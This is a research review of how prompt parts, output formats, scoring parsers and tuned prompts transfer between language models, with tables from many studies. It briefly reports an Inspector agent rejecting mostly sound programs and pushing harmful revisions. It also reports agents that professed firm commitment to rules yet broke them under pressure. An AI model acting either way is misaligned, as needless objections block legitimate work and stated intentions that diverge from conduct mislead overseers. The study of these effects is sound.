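Removing the explanations lowered the pass rate for both models in all six cases, but the size of the drop varied too much for a single figure to describe how much each model depends on them. When the Creator worked alone, Kimi's pass rate fell 47 points and Opus's fell 7. With an Inspector that couldn't run the tests, Opus's fell 100 points and Kimi's fell 27.

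With thin prompts, adding the Inspector had opposite effects on the two models. It raised Kimi's pass rate from 0% to 30% and lowered Opus's from 83% to 0%. With full prompts, it raised the pass rate by 10 points for both. A team that tested only the full prompts would have concluded that a second agent is equally useful with either model.

According to the logs, the collapse began when the Opus Inspector objected to constraints that the programs already satisfied. One was the growth condition, which requires the energy to become infinite as the volume approaches zero or infinity. Every program met this condition automatically because the rubber in the task cannot change volume. The Creator still responded to such objections by adding a term based on the determinant of the deformation, which measures volume change. This term broke a different constraint, material symmetry, in all 30 finished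 programs.

The Opus Inspector tended to raise false alarms with full prompts as well as thin ones. Across all the datasets, 97% of the programs it rejected under full prompts were sound, but the resulting revisions did little harm. Letting the Inspector run the numerical tests also prevented the collapse. Tacke and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to this model under these prompts, not to the use of two agents.

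The figure of 0% may also depend on the symmetry test including reflections. The determinant doesn't change when a material is rotated, but it changes sign under reflection, so the added term would probably have passed a test limited to rotations.

Each set-up had ten runs of three programs, and the later programs in each run were revisions of earlier ones, so the 30 programs are not independent trials. Opus's drop is still far too large to be due to chance. Kimi's improvement is less certain, because its nine successes could have come from as few as three runs.

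### Instructions about manner

The thin prompts removed information about physics. Other instructions mainly tell a model how to behave.

In *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, Breunig examined the system prompts of six coding agents. A system prompt is the standing text that a program sends to the model with every call. In an experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 ran inside Claude Code, once with that program's own system prompt and once with the one from OpenAI's Codex. With the Codex prompt, the agent read the documentation first and then implemented its solution in one attempt. With the Claude prompt, it tried something, saw what broke and fixed it.

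Both versions solved every problem in the chosen subset of SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The instructions changed how the agent worked, but the subset was too easy to show whether they also changed the agent's success rate. Breunig concludes that the system prompt determines whether an agent reaches the best performance its model allows, but identical perfect scores can't support that conclusion. The written results also cover only one model, so they provide no evidence about whether the instructions would have the same effects in other models.

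The prompts for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all include instructions to limit comments in code, and several encourage parallel tool calls. If developers keep having to correct the same habits in different models, those models probably share some tendencies, and the same corrective instruction may be useful in all of them. Breunig suggests that the habits come from similar training data.

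The best evidence here on an instruction about manner tested on several models comes from Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. They had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot and then make a choice, such as whether to take public transport or drive. Some of the conversations were simple, and others required people to compare and remember details. They used six choice problems to test for two well-known biases, the tendency to be swayed by how options are described and the preference for leaving things as they are.

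Models then played the part of each participant. One instruction described the model only as a participant in a study, and another told it to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases". Six problems and two kinds of conversation make 12 cases. The table shows in how many of these each model matched the human sample, meaning that it showed a significant bias where people did and no significant bias where they did not.

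| Model | Plain instruction | Told to be biased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3 | 7 | 6 |
| Llama 4 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 8 |

The stronger instruction lowered three scores, raised two and left two unchanged. With only 12 cases per model, even GPT-5's rise from 4 to 8 could be chance.

A reversal in this score can also occur when the instruction pushes the models in the same direction. GPT-4.1 already showed bias in three cases where people did not, and in five after the stronger instruction. The same shift would have brought a model that started with too little bias closer to the human results. The published summary doesn't separate errors of too much bias from errors of too little for the other models, so it's unclear whether this happened with GPT-5.

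### Developers' advice about old prompts

Developers who publish models expect some instructions to need revision. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* contains a section on reviewing prompts carried over from Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, and three pieces of its advice are specific enough to be useful here:

- Developers should test the "effort" setting again instead of keeping the value they chose for an earlier model. The setting controls how much a model thinks, and a level with the same name can mean a different amount of thinking in each model. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 at low effort scored close to Fable 5.1 at higher levels.
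- An instruction to answer directly without deliberating did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. A developer who wants quick replies should lower the effort setting.
- At low and medium effort, the model sometimes ends its turn before a long task is complete. Anthropic recommends adding text that tells it to finish the work.

These are recommendations, not controlled comparisons. The second, for instance, reports that an instruction failed on the new model but gives no result for an older one, so it doesn't show that the instruction's effect changed.

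Çelebi and Penczynski's results offer some independent support for retesting settings. With the long prompt, turning on reasoning raised the smallest Qwen's accuracy on the voting game by 10.5 points and barely changed the other three models' accuracy. The effect also depended on the task. With the short prompt, reasoning lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy by 11.5 points on the voting game and raised it by 19.7 points on the coordination games.

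Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives general techniques for all its current models, such as writing clear and explicit instructions, alongside separate guides to the peculiarities of individual models. If the guidance describes a technique for a particular model, developers should treat it as tested on that model and test it again before using it on another. This split between general and model-specific advice resembles the codebook results, where detailed content helped widely on tasks that needed it and smaller adjustments had less predictable effects.

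### Past observations and dialogue

A history is harder to study than an instruction because it usually grows while the agent works, and it mixes useful facts with stale ones. In the merging experiment, removing the history or the previous plan seemed to affect o3 and Gemini differently, but there were too few trials to establish that the effect on collisions differed.

In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) varied the length of the history. The benchmark turns nine experiments on rats and mice, such as finding a platform in a water maze, into small maps made of text characters. The model has to discover the goal from rewards. It can also write itself notes of up to 500 characters, which remain available after older observations drop out of the prompt.

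In the test, the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, fell steadily as the prompt included more past observations and actions.

| Past steps kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% |
| 3 | 46.7% |
| 5 | 31.1% |
| 10 | 26.7% |

Bugaud warns that the results are noisy. Each setting had 15 trials per task, so a 50% success rate on one task has a margin of error of about 25 points. The percentages in the table pool nine tasks, or 135 trials, which would reduce the margin to about 8 points if sampling were the only source of error.

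Scores apparently varied a lot between runs with the same settings. The study ran its default settings three times, as the baseline for different comparisons, and they scored 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7%. The 30-point drop from the shortest history to the longest is about twice that spread, so a longer history probably harmed this model, but the size of the harm is very uncertain. The differences between neighbouring rows could easily be noise.

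The same problem undermines another of the paper's conclusions, that asking for step-by-step reasoning makes performance worse. The prompt with that request scored 31.9%, against 46.7% for the default prompt, but another run of the default prompt scored 31.1%.

Bugaud varied the history in only one model, so the experiment cannot show whether the history's effect differs in size or direction in other models. Weak evidence suggests that stronger models make better use of a history. With the same five-step history, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time in a maze that requires the agent to remember which arms it has visited, while this Qwen model succeeded 10% of the time. But nobody tested Opus with a shorter or longer history, so its advantage may have nothing to do with the history.

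Pilli and Nallur removed a different kind of history, the conversation before a choice. They measured how often GPT-4.1 correctly predicted an individual participant's choice with and without that conversation in the prompt. Both prompts included the participant's demographic details.

| Choice problem | Without dialogue | With dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | 62% | 60% |
| Restaurant distance | 48% | 48% |
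| Public transport or car | 47% | 63% |
| Budget allocation | 72% | 72% |
| Investment | 62% | 76% |
| College job offer | 56% | 53% |

The dialogue helped on two problems, by 16 and 14 points, and made little difference on the others. Both gains remain statistically significant after a correction for six tests, according to a rough calculation that treats the scores as independent. So the effect of a history varied widely between tasks within the same model.

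The conversation seems to have helped the model through the chatbot's questions or the structure of the exchange, rather than through what it revealed about the person. In another test, Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed. A history can therefore affect behaviour even when much of what the user said in it is useless for the task.

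The accuracy figures for removing the whole dialogue come from GPT-4.1 alone. A smaller test compares GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1-mini on the 12 cases described earlier. Given only the choice problem, GPT-4.1 matched the human pattern in 9 cases and GPT-4.1-mini in 4. When the prompt also included the part of the dialogue that asked people to remember details, GPT-4.1 still matched 9, while GPT-4.1-mini matched 10.

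This suggests that the effect differs in size between the models, with no sign of a reversal. The evidence is weak because there are few cases and the bare prompt also lacked the instruction to act as a participant, which could account for some of the smaller model's improvement.

### Stored state

Some agents keep a description of their role and a record of past decisions in files, which the program loads into every new session. Operators who switch models usually load the same files into the new model and expect the agent to behave as before. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, using three open models: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

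The stored state described a "compliance-aware enterprise assistant" with four principles and included three memories of refusing to cut corners. The agent then faced workplace dilemmas from 12 regulated fields, and a follow-up message challenged its first decision. Another model judged whether the agent's final choice followed the rules. Every prompt contained the rules, including those without the stored state.

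| Model | Compliance without state | With state | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) |
| Gemma | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) |
| DeepSeek | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) |

When the models were given the same prompt with the same state loaded, the largest difference in compliance was 3.3 points, between GLM and Gemma. The effects of the prompt's components differed more, by 6.0 points between the same two models.

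The difference in effect between Gemma and GLM has a z of about 3.1, calculated from the published intervals, and is significant after a correction for the three possible pairs. The 4.6-point difference between Gemma and DeepSeek has a z of about 2.1 and isn't significant after the correction. The evidence therefore supports a difference in the size of the effect between Gemma and GLM but not a reversal of its direction, since GLM's slight fall is well within the margin of error.

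With the stored files, Gemma's rule violations fell by about two-thirds, from 8.8% to 2.9%, while GLM's didn't improve. GLM broke the rules in 6% of cases without the files, so it had room to improve, and a ceiling doesn't explain the difference. Gemma went from the least compliant of the three models to the most compliant, so a developer could choose a different model depending on whether the comparison included the files.

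The result is especially relevant to the claim that prompt components act as model-specific biases. The state added no rules or facts about the dilemmas and mostly favoured one way of responding to pressure, so it is a better example of a bias than the history of a moving car. But it is only one text, tested on 96 variations on 12 scenarios, and the result may look more certain than it is because the items are related.

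Asking the agents about their intentions did not reveal the difference. Before the dilemmas, Kang and colleagues asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and the judge rated every answer as a strong or absolute commitment to the rules. The models still broke the rules in 3% to 6% of runs with the state loaded.

The team also added an instruction, designed for use after a change of model, that told the agent its infrastructure had been updated but its identity and values had not. Compliance changed by +1.5 points for GLM, −1.4 for Gemma and −0.6 for DeepSeek, but none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

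The researchers wrote the state that all three models received, but a working agent's files often contain notes written by its previous model, which may be harder to transfer. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which memories stored in a fixed set of fields transferred reliably in a model upgrade. With compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model replaced which.

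## Output constraints and the way answers are scored

A model's score on a test depends partly on the software that reads its replies. The output schema can therefore lower a score even when the model is able to do the task. This can happen by three routes:

- The required form changes how the model reasons, for instance by leaving no room for working.
- The model gives the right answer in a form that the scoring program can't read, so the answer counts as wrong.
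- An agent chooses a sensible action, but the program can't carry it out.

If two models seem to respond differently to a schema only because a program misreads one model's answers, better scoring will remove the difference. It won't do so if the schema changes how the models reason or stops them from acting.

### One reply, two parsers

A parser is a program that turns the text of a reply into data. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.8 Flash Next control a desktop computer to insert an audio file into a presentation. The model was instructed to give the position of each click as two whole numbers of pixels, x and y. For one click, it wrote x=[780], y=[126], and the square brackets make each number a list with one item.

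| Step | Strict parser | Lenient parser |
|---|---|---|
| Read the action | Click | Click |
| Read x | Expects a number, finds a list, rejects the reply | Finds a list with one number, takes 780 |
| Read y | Not reached | Takes 126 |
| Result | Nothing happens | Click at (780, 126) |

The experiment used a strict parser. The model had three attempts, with no explanation of the error, and broke the parser's rule each time, so it scored zero without having clicked anything. The same model completed the task with a different set of commands.

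A lenient parser would have let the model continue, but the click might have landed in the wrong place. Such parsers fix a malformed reply by assuming what it means, and the assumption can be wrong. In the other set of commands, positions run from 0 to 999 whatever the size of the screen. If the model was using that scale, 780 meant a point about 1,500 pixels across the 1,920-pixel screen.

### Early findings about format

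Researchers first noticed the problem in tests with short questions. In 2023, for example, Sclar and colleagues found the 76-point gap between equivalent formats in such tests. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues then tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' scores and which ones ranked highest.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) review this work and dispute its usual interpretation, arguing that much of the variation comes from rigid scoring. They cite a 2024 study by Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, who found no format that was consistently best across models. They also give an example in which labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open models. These results seem to show that the best format for one model is often not the best for another.

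### Rescoring the answers by meaning

One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates differed in wording, option labels and requested reply format.

For multiple-choice questions, the rigid scoring program took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, without using a written reply. One template asked for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this format will start with "I", so the probabilities of the options at that point may reveal little about its choice. For questions about stories, the program counted the words that the reply shared with a reference answer, so "Fifty years" got half credit when the reference was "50 years".

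Hua and colleagues then had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply meant the same as the reference answer. The effect was dramatic on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With rigid scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give, to 90%. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points. With the judge, it was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible for 12 scores with so small a standard deviation. It may be a misprint for 1.7.)

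They also ranked the models under each template and calculated the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if the order never changes. The three multiple-choice rows below each compare the same four open models.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
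| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The improvement is largest on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models' rankings still changed a good deal from one template to another. On MATH, the rigid program could already recognise equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. Stable scoring therefore doesn't require a language model if the parser is good enough.

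These correlations measure whether the same *model* comes first under every template, whereas prompt transfer depends on whether the same *template* is best for every model. The spread of scores is more informative about transfer. With the judge, the four open models' scores on ARC-Challenge had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.1 points across the 12 templates. A template picked at random would typically score less than 2 points below the best, so it would hardly matter if the best template differed between models.

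### The human check and its limits

A judge that accepts too many wrong answers could make scores look stable, so Hua and colleagues had three students check a sample by hand. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. Cohen's κ was 0.92 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for the stories, at 0.67.

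In the same check, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those in GPQA Diamond. The models always chose their most probable token (greedy decoding), so random sampling can't explain these changes. Gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average score, but they may not for an agent, because one different decision can change the steps that follow.

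The wording of the judge's prompt may also cause scores to vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two judging prompts with the same meaning on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7 of 10. Those judges had to decide which response was better. Checking an answer against a reference is easier, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same ARC-Challenge results with a different judge.

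Their result covers single replies to questions, mostly from small models, with greedy decoding, and the templates left the content of each task unchanged. It therefore doesn't show how removing a history or an instruction to keep a distance affects a model. It also can't explain differences in collision rates, because a simulator measures those without comparing text with a reference answer.

Later evidence suggests that some of the sensitivity is real even in strong models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows four of the eight models. Each figure is the loss in percentage points from the most harmful alteration of that kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

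| Model | Typos and other word-level errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, a result that broadly supports Hua and colleagues. Word-level errors lowered all eight models' scores by similar amounts, between 6.5 and 9.4 points. The loss from extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks varied far more, from 0.8 to 21.6 points. Each figure is for the most harmful alteration, so the typical loss is smaller. Some of the loss may still come from replies in the wrong form, because the models had to reply with an answer letter.

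Romanou and colleagues report that a single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only two closely matched models swapped places.

### Models that produce no text

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, which search software compares with other lists to find similar texts. The model writes no reply for a parser to misread, and the fixed-point experiment had no correct answers to misread either. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models on 11 datasets, with about 40 short instructions for each dataset.

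With the default instructions, bge-small ranked last of the six models. It ranked first when it received its best instruction for every dataset and its rivals received their worst. The same method could put any of the models first. The changes were smaller when the rivals kept their default instructions. For example, bge-large rose from fifth to third.

Misread replies therefore can't fully explain prompt sensitivity. But the changes in rank are weak evidence of a prompt-model interaction, because they could occur even if every model responded to the instructions the same way. Suppose one instruction scored 10 points higher than another in all six models. A model given the better instruction would still move up the ranking if its rivals were given the worse one. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also chose the best instructions using the same data that determined the ranks, which exaggerates the gains.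 Their models had at most 0.6 billion weights.

### How a required format changes reasoning

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer questions freely or in one of four formats, including JSON, which programs commonly use to exchange data. The reasoning tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the prompt requested a format but no software enforced it.

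| Model | All reasoning tasks and formats | Logic puzzles in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −6.6 | −8.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −11.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | +13.5 |

On the logic puzzles, the same request lowered GPT-5 nano's accuracy and raised that of GPT-5.4 nano, a later model from the same company. The two effects differ by 24.8 points. With 500 puzzles per condition, a rough calculation that treats all the scores as independent gives a z of more than 5. This reversal is clear, and it is much stronger evidence than anything in the merging experiment.

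Misread answers are unlikely to explain the difference in scores. The puzzles were multiple-choice, and when a reply wasn't valid JSON, a second program searched the text for the answer. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 nano's free and structured replies and found that most of the failed free replies contained reasoning errors. They suggest that the template helped the model work through the constraints in order.

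For the maths problems, they did find the kind of error that Hua and colleagues describe. Their scoring program missed correct answers in unfamiliar markup, which made the formats seem more harmful than they were. Some of the harm remained after they switched to a language-model judge. Qwen3 8B still lost 9.1 points on maths when asked for JSON.

The harm seems to come from having to reason and format at the same time. Among the open models, 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free ones, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the structured reply was much shorter or much longer. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call. Letting the model think before replying also worked on most of the reasoning tasks. Both models in the merging experiment think before they reply,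 so the schema may not have harmed their reasoning much, but Mohammad and colleagues never varied the schema.

### Requesting a format and enforcing it

Many companies that serve models can guarantee a valid format through constrained decoding. At each step, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the format, then rescales the rest. Suppose a model would start its reply with "Let" 80% of the time and with an opening brace 20% of the time. If the reply must be a JSON object, the brace becomes certain, and the model has to continue from an opening it usually would not have produced.

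Lee and colleagues found that requesting the format lowered the open models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing it raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%, so making replies readable is not enough to recover the accuracy lost by requesting the format.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points in three models, whereas enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement. Even within Lee and colleagues' results, enforcing XML, another data format, lowered GPT-5.4 nano's maths score by 59.4 points and GPT-5 nano's by only 1.6. GPT-5.4 nano filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve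 by algebraic constraints."

### How much the schema asks for

The complexity of the schema also matters. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models 100 hard maths problems using three prompts. The first was a short request to think step by step. The second required a long JSON schema with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. The third asked for the same content as the schema, but in prose.

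| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan concludes that a schema harms models with little spare capacity, but the two largest losses seem to have different causes. Nearly half of Haiku's JSON replies were cut off at the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, its accuracy rose to 84.0%, so most of its apparent difficulty with JSON came from the token limit, which isn't part of the prompt. The higher limit hardly helped GPT-4o-mini, none of whose replies had been cut off.

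Sonnet's immunity to format is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated the test with the long schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to changes on the provider's servers, because results for the other prompts were stable. But if a server change harms only replies with a long schema, users of the model would still see an effect of format.

A light schema with one field for reasoning did little harm to any of the models. With a schema that asked only for the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 17.0%, from 56.3% without a schema, while Haiku's rose from 86.0% to 89.7%. Fan also cites work by Yuan and colleagues, who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Large effects therefore seem to depend on particular combinations of model, task and schema.

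### When the reply is an action

The objection about rigid scoring is much weaker for agents. A human judge might understand what Qwen meant by x=[780], but the desktop still receives no click. Zhao and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving models the same 55 desktop tasks with two sets of commands. One set used a separate function for each action and gave positions in pixels. The other used a single function for all actions and gave positions on a scale from 0 to 999.

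| Model | Separate functions | Single function |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 87.7% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 28.9% | 81.6% |

Each model did well with the commands that the other handled badly. The pattern held on average across 18 matched settings, where switching from the single function to separate ones raised Kimi's score by 38.5 points and lowered Qwen's by 34.5. The two sets of commands differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the reversal.

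Unreadable replies explain only part of the 53 points Qwen lost with separate functions. Repeated format errors ended 20 of its 55 attempts with separate functions and 2 with the single function. Even if Qwen would otherwise have completed the task in all 18 extra cases, that would account for only 33 points. Qwen also ran out of its 50 allowed decisions in 16 attempts with separate functions and 2 with the single function.

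How the program responds to errors can matter as much as the format. When Zhao and colleagues added an error message to the next request, Qwen corrected 98.7% of its invalid replies within three tries. It still scored zero in 38% of the attempts that included such a correction.

Sometimes an attempt fails because the model's output doesn't match the format expected by the software that runs it. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), 60 attempts by one model ended because its last reply contained a tool call in a format that the serving software didn't recognise. The model usually used a format that worked. The benchmark kept the scores, with a warning that they mainly reflect how well the model works with that version of the software.

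*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of calling tools, JSON and short Python scripts, in 14 models. On 309 tasks, switching to scripts lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 81.9% to 55.0% and raised GPT-5.6-Terra's from 73.5% to 84.1%. Chance is unlikely to explain either change. GPT-4o and two other models often wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed an actual line break, which made it crash. Patel and colleagues attribute this to model generation, but that doesn't fully fit the results, because GPT-5.4-mini made the error while GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, released seven months earlier, did well with scripts.

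Sending every model the same schema doesn't always avoid these problems. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out that OpenAI's strict mode requires every field to be present, with an empty value for optional ones, while Gemini supports only part of a common schema language. It recommends using the same rules for parsing, repairing and retrying replies when comparing models. In the merging experiment, the simulator fell back on the last valid plan, so a formatting error would have looked like a driver failing to react.

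### Adapting a prompt to another model's format

Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) treated these differences as a practical problem in moving prompts between models. Their paper, *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, used prompts that extract product details, such as colour or screen size, as JSON. They divided each prompt into the meaning of the task, the structure of the output and the conventions of the model's provider. An automatic search then adapted the structure and conventions to each new model and left the meaning unchanged.

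The prompts were tested on a dataset of 128,000 product records and scored by F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of correct values that the model extracted.

| Model | Original prompt reused | Adapted prompt, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.1% | 76.5% |
| Nova Pro | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Nova Premier | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.7% | 78.3% |
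| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.9% | 77.5% |

Adaptation helped all five models by about 0.5 to 1.5 points and did about as well as experts who rewrote the prompts by hand. It also tripled the cost of each call for the two Claude models. Most of the gain came from finding more values. That could be because fewer records were unreadable, or because the models more often filled in a value instead of reporting that there was none.

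Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a task transfers reliably between models, while schema enforcement and provider-specific formatting need adapting. The small losses from reusing the original prompt are consistent with the first claim. But the researchers deliberately kept the meaning fixed, so they didn't test whether rewording the task's rules for each model would improve results further.

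## What happens when a tuned prompt is moved to another model

Amazon's system adapted every prompt to its new model. Developers can also copy a prompt unchanged from the model they tuned it on (the source model) to another model (the target model). Whether the copied prompt counts as a success depends on what they compare it with.

### Two yardsticks

One comparison is with the untuned seed prompt. The other is with the native prompt, which comes from tuning on the target model itself. All the scores in these definitions are the target model's:

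gain over seed = score with the moved prompt − score with the seed prompt

target regret = score with the native prompt − score with the moved prompt

The two add up to the room for improvement, which is how much native tuning raised the score.

Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM (2026) measured all three scores in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*. In one comparison, they tuned prompts on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and used them unchanged with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Besides HotpotQA, the tasks were IFBench (following precise instructions), LiveBench-Math (competition problems) and HoVer (finding the documents needed to check a claim).

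| Task | Seed | Moved from mini | Native | Gain over seed | Target regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.2% | 50.4% | 52.8% | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| IFBench | 21.3% | 44.5% | 47.1% | 23.2 | 2.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 63.0% | 67.9% | 68.9% | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| HoVer | 48.0% | 54.8% | 62.1% | 6.8 | 7.3 |

The moved prompt beat the seed on every task and trailed the native prompt on every task. Each figure is an average over three searches, and the regret on the first three tasks is small enough that it could be variation between searches. The regret on HoVer is too large for that. The moved prompt clearly improved on the seed there, but it gained only 6.8 points, less than half of the 14.1 gained by native tuning. Tuning on Haiku cost about $81 in model calls for that task. Copying the prompt is a good option for a developer who can't spend that much, but getting the other seven points would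 require tuning again.

Target regret can also be negative, because a native prompt is only the best that a particular search found.

### Losses on programming problems

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, report large regrets. These are their main examples from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Source model | Target model | Moved prompt | Native prompt | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
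| GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | 68.70% | 79.47% | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | o3 | 92.27% | 98.37% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | 96.95% | 99.39% | 2.4 |

The prompts moved in the first two rows may have been effectively untuned. In the paper, Llama scores 68.7% with GPT-5's tuned prompt, with GPT-4o's prompt and with the default prompt, and o3's 92.27% appears elsewhere as its score with a GPT-4o prompt that, according to the caption, "can also be viewed as a default prompt". If the moved prompts were untuned, their gain over the seed was zero by construction, and the regret measures only the benefit of tuning for the target, not whether a tuned prompt keeps its value in another model. The third row doesn't have this problem, but it amounts to only four more failures out of 164.

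The native prompts may also have had an advantage. The search for them used 50 questions and HumanEval's own scoring, so it probably included problems that later counted in the test. The source model's search would have used such problems too, but only the native prompts were selected by how well the target model did on them.

Moves between sizes of the same model provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues, for example, moved tuned prompts from Llama 3.1 70B to the 8B version and from Qwen3 32B to 8B. Prompts tuned for the target model scored highest in nearly all cases. On xCodeEval, a harder set of programming problems, the moved prompts scored up to 50–70% lower than those prompts.

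On Terminal-Bench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands, tuning a prompt for GPT-4o raised its success rate from 15% to 18.75%. When o3 was given the same prompt, it did no better than with the default one. GPT-4o's gain was only three tasks out of 80, though, so there was little improvement to transfer.

In a travel-planning test, whether prompts tuned on GPT-4o helped o3 depended on the measure. With the tuned prompts, o3 delivered a plan of some kind for 83% of requests, compared with 59% with the default prompts, and met 29% of the users' explicit constraints, compared with 12%. On the strictest measure, it produced a fully acceptable plan for 1 of 180 requests with the tuned prompts and 3 with the default prompts.

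### Translating a prompt

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to learn what changes a new model needs and apply them to prompts for other tasks. It works as follows:

1. Choose practice tasks (they used 54, all in programming) and tune two prompts for each, one on the source model and one on the target. GPT-5 does the rewriting, guided by a score that gives 80% of the weight to the answer and 20% to properties such as valid syntax.
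2. Have GPT-5 compare the two prompts for each task and summarise the systematic differences.
3. For a new task, have GPT-5 rewrite the source model's prompt in line with that summary, without testing the target model on the task.

Amazon's study kept the meaning of each prompt fixed, but these rewrites can change the content as well as the form. The table gives four of the 15 results. For the third column, GPT-5 rewrote the prompt with no information about the target model except its name.

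| Benchmark and target | Copied | Rewritten without summary | Rewritten with summary | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Llama 3.1 70B | 68.70% | 78.66% | 79.88% | 79.47% |
| HumanEval, o3 | 92.27% | 92.68% | 97.15% | 98.37% |
| CodeContests, o3 | 48.61% | 31.88% | 56.36% | 58.79% |
| CodeContests, o4-mini | 40.12% | 57.70% | 58.79% | 47.88% |

With the summary, the rewritten prompt scored higher than the copied one in all 15 combinations of three target models and five benchmarks. Without it, GPT-5's rewrite still did so in 11. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having a strong model rewrite the prompt, while the summary helps to avoid bad rewrites like the one that lowered o3's CodeContests score by nearly 17 points. If the copied prompts were really defaults, the method improved ordinary prompts rather than repairing tuned ones.

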